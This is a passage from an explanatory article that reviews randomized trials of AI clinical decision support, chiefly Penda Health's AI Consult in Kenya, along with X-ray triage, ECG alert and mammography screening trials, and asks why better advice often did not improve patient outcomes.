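| These, and whether the patient would come back | 100 |

With only the scan, the best a system can do is recommend an outpatient biopsy to everyone, which is right for 60 patients however capable the model is. If the record allows a good estimate of life expectancy, a model that can read it is right for 70, and one that also asks the patient about biopsies is right for 85. So the defender of current models is correct that reading the record and asking the patient could remove much of the problem, provided that somebody connects the model to the record and the patient answers.

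The last 15 patients are harder to identify. Many of them intend to return, then lose their ride or can't get the day off work. A model could estimate the risk from their past missed appointments, but it would be wrong about some of them. The hospital might do more good by paying for a taxi, which would make the outpatient biopsy the right plan after all.

A good model can at least identify the missing fact. It could describe an outpatient biopsy as reasonable if the patient can come back within two weeks, and recommend doing the biopsy now if not. This advice is more useful than a single confident answer, because someone at the bedside can find out in a minute whether the patient can return.

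### Drugs nobody can supply

Telling a model which treatments are unavailable doesn't give patients access to them. Watson favored immunotherapy for lung cancer patients in Beijing when Chinese regulators had not approved the drugs. A current model with an up-to-date list of approved drugs would recommend chemotherapy instead. Doctors would have fewer recommendations to ignore, but their patients would get the same chemotherapy as before.

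The model might still help by finding a clinical trial the patient could join or a similar drug that is available. If a drug is approved but not covered, the model could help the doctor write the appeal. Whether the patient then gets the drug depends on the trial's organizers or the insurer. In the nodule example, 15 patients need a PET scan. If the hospital has no scanner and can't send them elsewhere, they won't get one, however much information the system has about them.

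## Trials that measured what happened to patients

AMIE was tested with actors as patients, and the doctors in the GPT-4 trials worked from written cases. In Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model in ordinary clinics and counted how many patients failed to recover. Their trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), compared clinicians who used AI Consult, Penda Health's tool, with clinicians who worked without it.

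The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often can't consult a senior colleague. A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The researchers assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would also use that knowledge on the next patient.

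AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record. When the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The model returns a color and, if it flags a concern, a suggestion. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician can choose whether to read the suggestion. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians can always keep their original plan.

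The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Two family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient's clinician was in.

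### Better records, similar recovery

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool but is compatible with no effect. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group.

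The physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and here the AI group did clearly better. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. If half of the plans had been appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that 63% were appropriate with it.

These ratings measure what clinicians wrote. The software let them copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. The researchers also counted specific actions for a few common conditions, and these changed little:

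| Action | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Diagnosed malnutrition in children under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Chance could explain each of these differences, and some of the groups are small. But if diagnoses and plans had improved as much as the ratings suggest, at least a few of these rows would probably show a clear benefit from the tool.

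Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Those in the AI group spent an adjusted $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient to run. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and left out the costs of the record system and staff training.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool than without it (an odds ratio of about 1.08), but after adjustment they were less common. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Randomization gave each group about the same number of clinicians, but it didn't balance the number of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's, while the Pipeline clinic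 supplied 2% and 13%.

This could reverse the result. In an invented example with two clinics, Clinic A has sicker patients and treats most of the AI group.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the AI group has a higher overall failure rate because more of its patients went to clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic would show the benefit.

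The trial's adjustment also accounted for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians with many patients and many failures could have contributed to the reversal.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't prove a benefit. Its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they are not independent, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average of all of them.

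The estimated effect is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

### What the trial could have missed

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few medical tools have such a large effect. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial would need to detect smaller reductions from 2%. The estimates use the standard formula for comparing two percentages, assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and apply the trial's adjustment for similar results among patients of the same clinician.

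| Failure rate with the tool | Share of failures prevented | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 32,000 |
| 1.75% | 12.5% | 139,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients, because the difference has to stand out from chance variation. A trial with 9,347 patients would miss a real reduction of a quarter more than half the time. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but outside statisticians estimated that this could take more than 100,000 patients.

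Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Someone with a cold, for example, gets better just as quickly if the clinician mistakes one cold virus for another. About 60% of patients in the trial had a fever or an infection. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), co-author Alastair Denniston says that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when so many conditions clear up on their own.

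Other benefits would take longer than two weeks to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who, after the trial, was brought to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment.

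Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. He might well have recovered from the cold within 14 days, and the trial would have counted that as a success. One case can't show how often this happens, but a 14-day measure could also miss the benefit of correctly diagnosing high blood pressure, because that benefit may take years to appear.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the small difference. Clinicians without the tool may have picked up habits from colleagues in the same clinic who had it. Penda also audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so its care may already have been too good to improve much. The tool could help more in clinics with lower standards, although those clinics may also have fewer of the tests and drugs needed to act on its advice.

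### Where the advice stopped having an effect

The physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, or about 92% in total. They considered it somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. Partly following the advice can be reasonable, for example when a clinician prescribes the right drug but skips a test the patient doesn't need. But the physicians judged the clinician's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians fully followed or ignored the advice in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions were to follow it partly. That is at least half of the 573 cases of partial compliance.

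The physicians worked from the records, and the clinicians might have had reasons that were not written there. A patient may have said that he couldn't pay for a test, or a mother may have been in a hurry to get home.

In diabetes care, the problem arose at a later step, after clinicians had assessed the patients' risk. Clinicians in the AI group classed 1,447 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, but only 74 (5.1%) had a test, compared with 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) in the comparison group. A more accurate risk assessment would have made little difference to the other 1,373 patients in the AI group, because nobody tested them.

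The paper doesn't explain why testing was so rare. Cost is one possible reason, since patients paid cash for about 44% of visits in an earlier study at Penda. Clinicians may also have had no time to discuss diabetes with someone who came in with a cough.

Significantly fewer patients in the AI group were classed as at risk (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model identified some patients as already having diabetes, which would make the lower figure an improvement. That is possible, but it would not explain why so few of the patients still classed as at risk had a test.

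### The earlier study at Penda

Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, had studied nearly the same tool from January to April 2025. They also assigned clinicians at random, but did so within each clinic, which avoids most of the imbalance in the later trial. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. Errors were still common, which counts against the idea that Penda's care was already too good to benefit from the tool.

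The study counted a physician's score of 1 or 2 out of 5 as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error only modestly more often than would be expected by chance. The AI group also wrote longer notes, which may have raised its scores. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The later trial had funding from the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

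Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups than the error rates did. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients.

Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients Penda reached were still unwell. Most of the errors therefore didn't stop patients from feeling better within eight days. Even if treatment errors caused every failure to recover, and preventing 13% of the errors prevented 13% of the failures, the share of patients still unwell would fall only from 4.3% to about 3.7%. In the later trial, under the same assumptions, treatment failure would fall from 2% to about 1.75%, and a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect that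 difference. The two studies are therefore consistent, even though only one reports a clear improvement.

Patients' behavior can also be a misleading sign of good care. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs went elsewhere for more care, as did 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Someone with a cold who wants an antibiotic may be happier to get one than to hear that it won't help. In the later trial, a patient who came back with unresolved symptoms could count as a treatment failure, so a clinician who rightly refused an antibiotic might have looked worse.

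### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

The earlier study suggests that clinicians' response to the tool can change. In its first weeks, the final alert was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see it. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the drugs, so the advice came too late. The software was also slow when many people used it at once.

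Penda made the software faster and taught clinicians to write notes during the visit. Experienced colleagues coached them, and managers showed each clinician how often he or she left alerts red compared with others. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

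A clinician could turn an alert from red to green by changing the notes without changing the treatment, so the lower rate alone is weak evidence that treatment improved. But the physicians who rated the visits didn't see the alerts, and they also found fewer errors. Some clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group.

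The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a good test of what happens when a clinic simply switches the software on. It may understate what the tool can do with coaching, but coaching also has drawbacks. In the earlier study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference that matters when the waiting room is full.

The earlier study ended on April 18, 2025, and the trial began four days later in the same network. Unless the new random assignment matched the old one, some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had probably used AI Consult until that week. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

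Penda's reviewers thought that correct use of AI Consult could have prevented two deaths in the earlier study. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool ran in the background and raised several red alerts that recommended a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the clinician had no access to it. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The model recommended oxygen, but in those early weeks the red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

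### Why not count only the patients whose clinicians used the tool?

If clinicians ignore much of the advice, comparing only the patients whose clinicians followed it with patients in the other group can be misleading. In a trial of an AI stethoscope, for example, doctors used the device less and less over time, according to StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog from New Zealand. The researchers compared patients who had been examined with the device to apparently similar patients in the control group, and found that doctors had detected heart failure 2.3 times as often and atrial fibrillation 3.5 times as often in the patients examined with it.

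These differences could reflect a real benefit, but the doctors chose which patients to examine and may have picked the ones with symptoms. As StatsChat points out, the comparison is no longer randomized, so it depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups.

The two methods can give very different results. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, describes an English trial in which software chose people at high risk of atrial fibrillation for testing. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.6% of the high-risk people in the testing group and 4.9% of those in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who took the tests, the figure was 9.4%. A clinic that bought the software would probably not find twice as many cases, because many of its patients would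 never take the tests.

### Faster X-ray reports, the same wait for a diagnosis

In an English trial of chest X-rays, hospital staff acted on the AI's advice, as clinicians in Kenya often had not, but they saved time at a step that caused little of the delay. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analyzed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five groups of hospitals. AI software read every X-ray and, on randomly chosen days, moved the ones that looked abnormal to the front of the queue for a human reader.

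| Median time from X-ray | With AI priority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference is too large to be due to chance. The software saved about 13 hours, but the median wait for a diagnosis without it was 46 days. Even if every diagnosis had come 13 hours earlier, the wait would have been only about 1% shorter.

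The AI marked the X-ray as abnormal for 503 of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, though not always for a reason connected with the cancer. Woznitza and colleagues argue that a somewhat more accurate program would probably not have changed the result. They blame limited capacity, since England has few CT scanners for its population and too few radiologists. The national standard is a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the whole trial took place that soon.

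An earlier trial without AI had changed more of the process. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), a radiographer read the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 49 people in the trial had cancer, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that patients benefit when a faster reading comes with prompt access to a CT scan.

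AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported that, in the X-ray trial's interim results, patients got a CT after 27 days with AI priority and 32 days without it, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared in the full trial, which had data on 13,347 scans.

The trial can't show whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers, because they could see the AI's markings in both groups. AI may have some potential to help, since in 53 people with cancer it had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the AI result and the human report were abnormal.

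But the AI also raised many false alarms. Experts reviewed most of the X-rays where the AI and the report disagreed, and about three-quarters of the disagreements needed no action. A hospital that sent every flagged patient for a CT would make the CT queue longer for everyone.

### An electrocardiogram alert that may have saved lives

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert system on hospital patients in Taiwan. The software read each electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the patient's risk of dying. It warned the doctor if the risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About 10% of patients in emergency departments and hospital wards are above that cutoff.

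The trial randomly assigned 15,965 patients, treated by 39 doctors, to the alerts or ordinary care. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the ordinary care group. That is about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the true effect could be close to zero.

Other results make a real benefit more plausible. The death rate fell mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), whose doctors got a warning, and these patients received more intensive care than similar patients without alerts. If the death rate had fallen equally among patients who triggered no alert, chance would have been a more likely explanation.

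Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know how the alert reduced deaths. Some of them may profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals, so an independent trial would be valuable.

Few trials provide this kind of evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in 2024 that none of the 88 randomized trials of medical AI published by then had reducing deaths as its main goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes only one randomized trial whose main result was a mortality benefit, the Taiwanese trial.

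The patients were much sicker than those in Kenya, so there were more deaths to prevent and an effect was easier to detect. They were also in a hospital already, where the doctor who got the warning could order closer monitoring or move the patient to intensive care. At Penda, a clinician who suspected diabetes had to arrange a test for someone who had come about something else and might not come back.

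But an alert in a hospital doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a similar trial of software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG. The usual next step is an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), which doctors ordered for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the other group. Death rates were also almost the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Since the software didn't lead to more scans, it is unsurprising that it didn't reduce deaths.

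### Mammograms with less work

AI can also be worth using if patients do as well as before and staff have less work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial instead used AI to score each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read the others, according to Lund University. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

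*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years after a woman's final screening. The radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening.

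There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result just met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

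Earlier results from the same trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found at screening, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*. Some of the additional cancers could be overdiagnoses. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into nearby tissue, which is somewhat reassuring because noninvasive cancers are more likely to be harmless.

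This use of AI required very little change to the care that followed. Radiologists already decided which women to call back, and the clinics that examined and treated them already existed. A radiologist who agreed with the AI about a suspicious area could call the woman back as usual, while the Kenyan clinicians had to revise a plan they might already have explained to the patient.

The trial doesn't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer. Finding that out would take many more years of follow-up. The reduction in reading work is better established, but patients gain only if the hospitals use the saved time well. Sweden has too few breast radiologists, so they could spend that time on women waiting for a biopsy.
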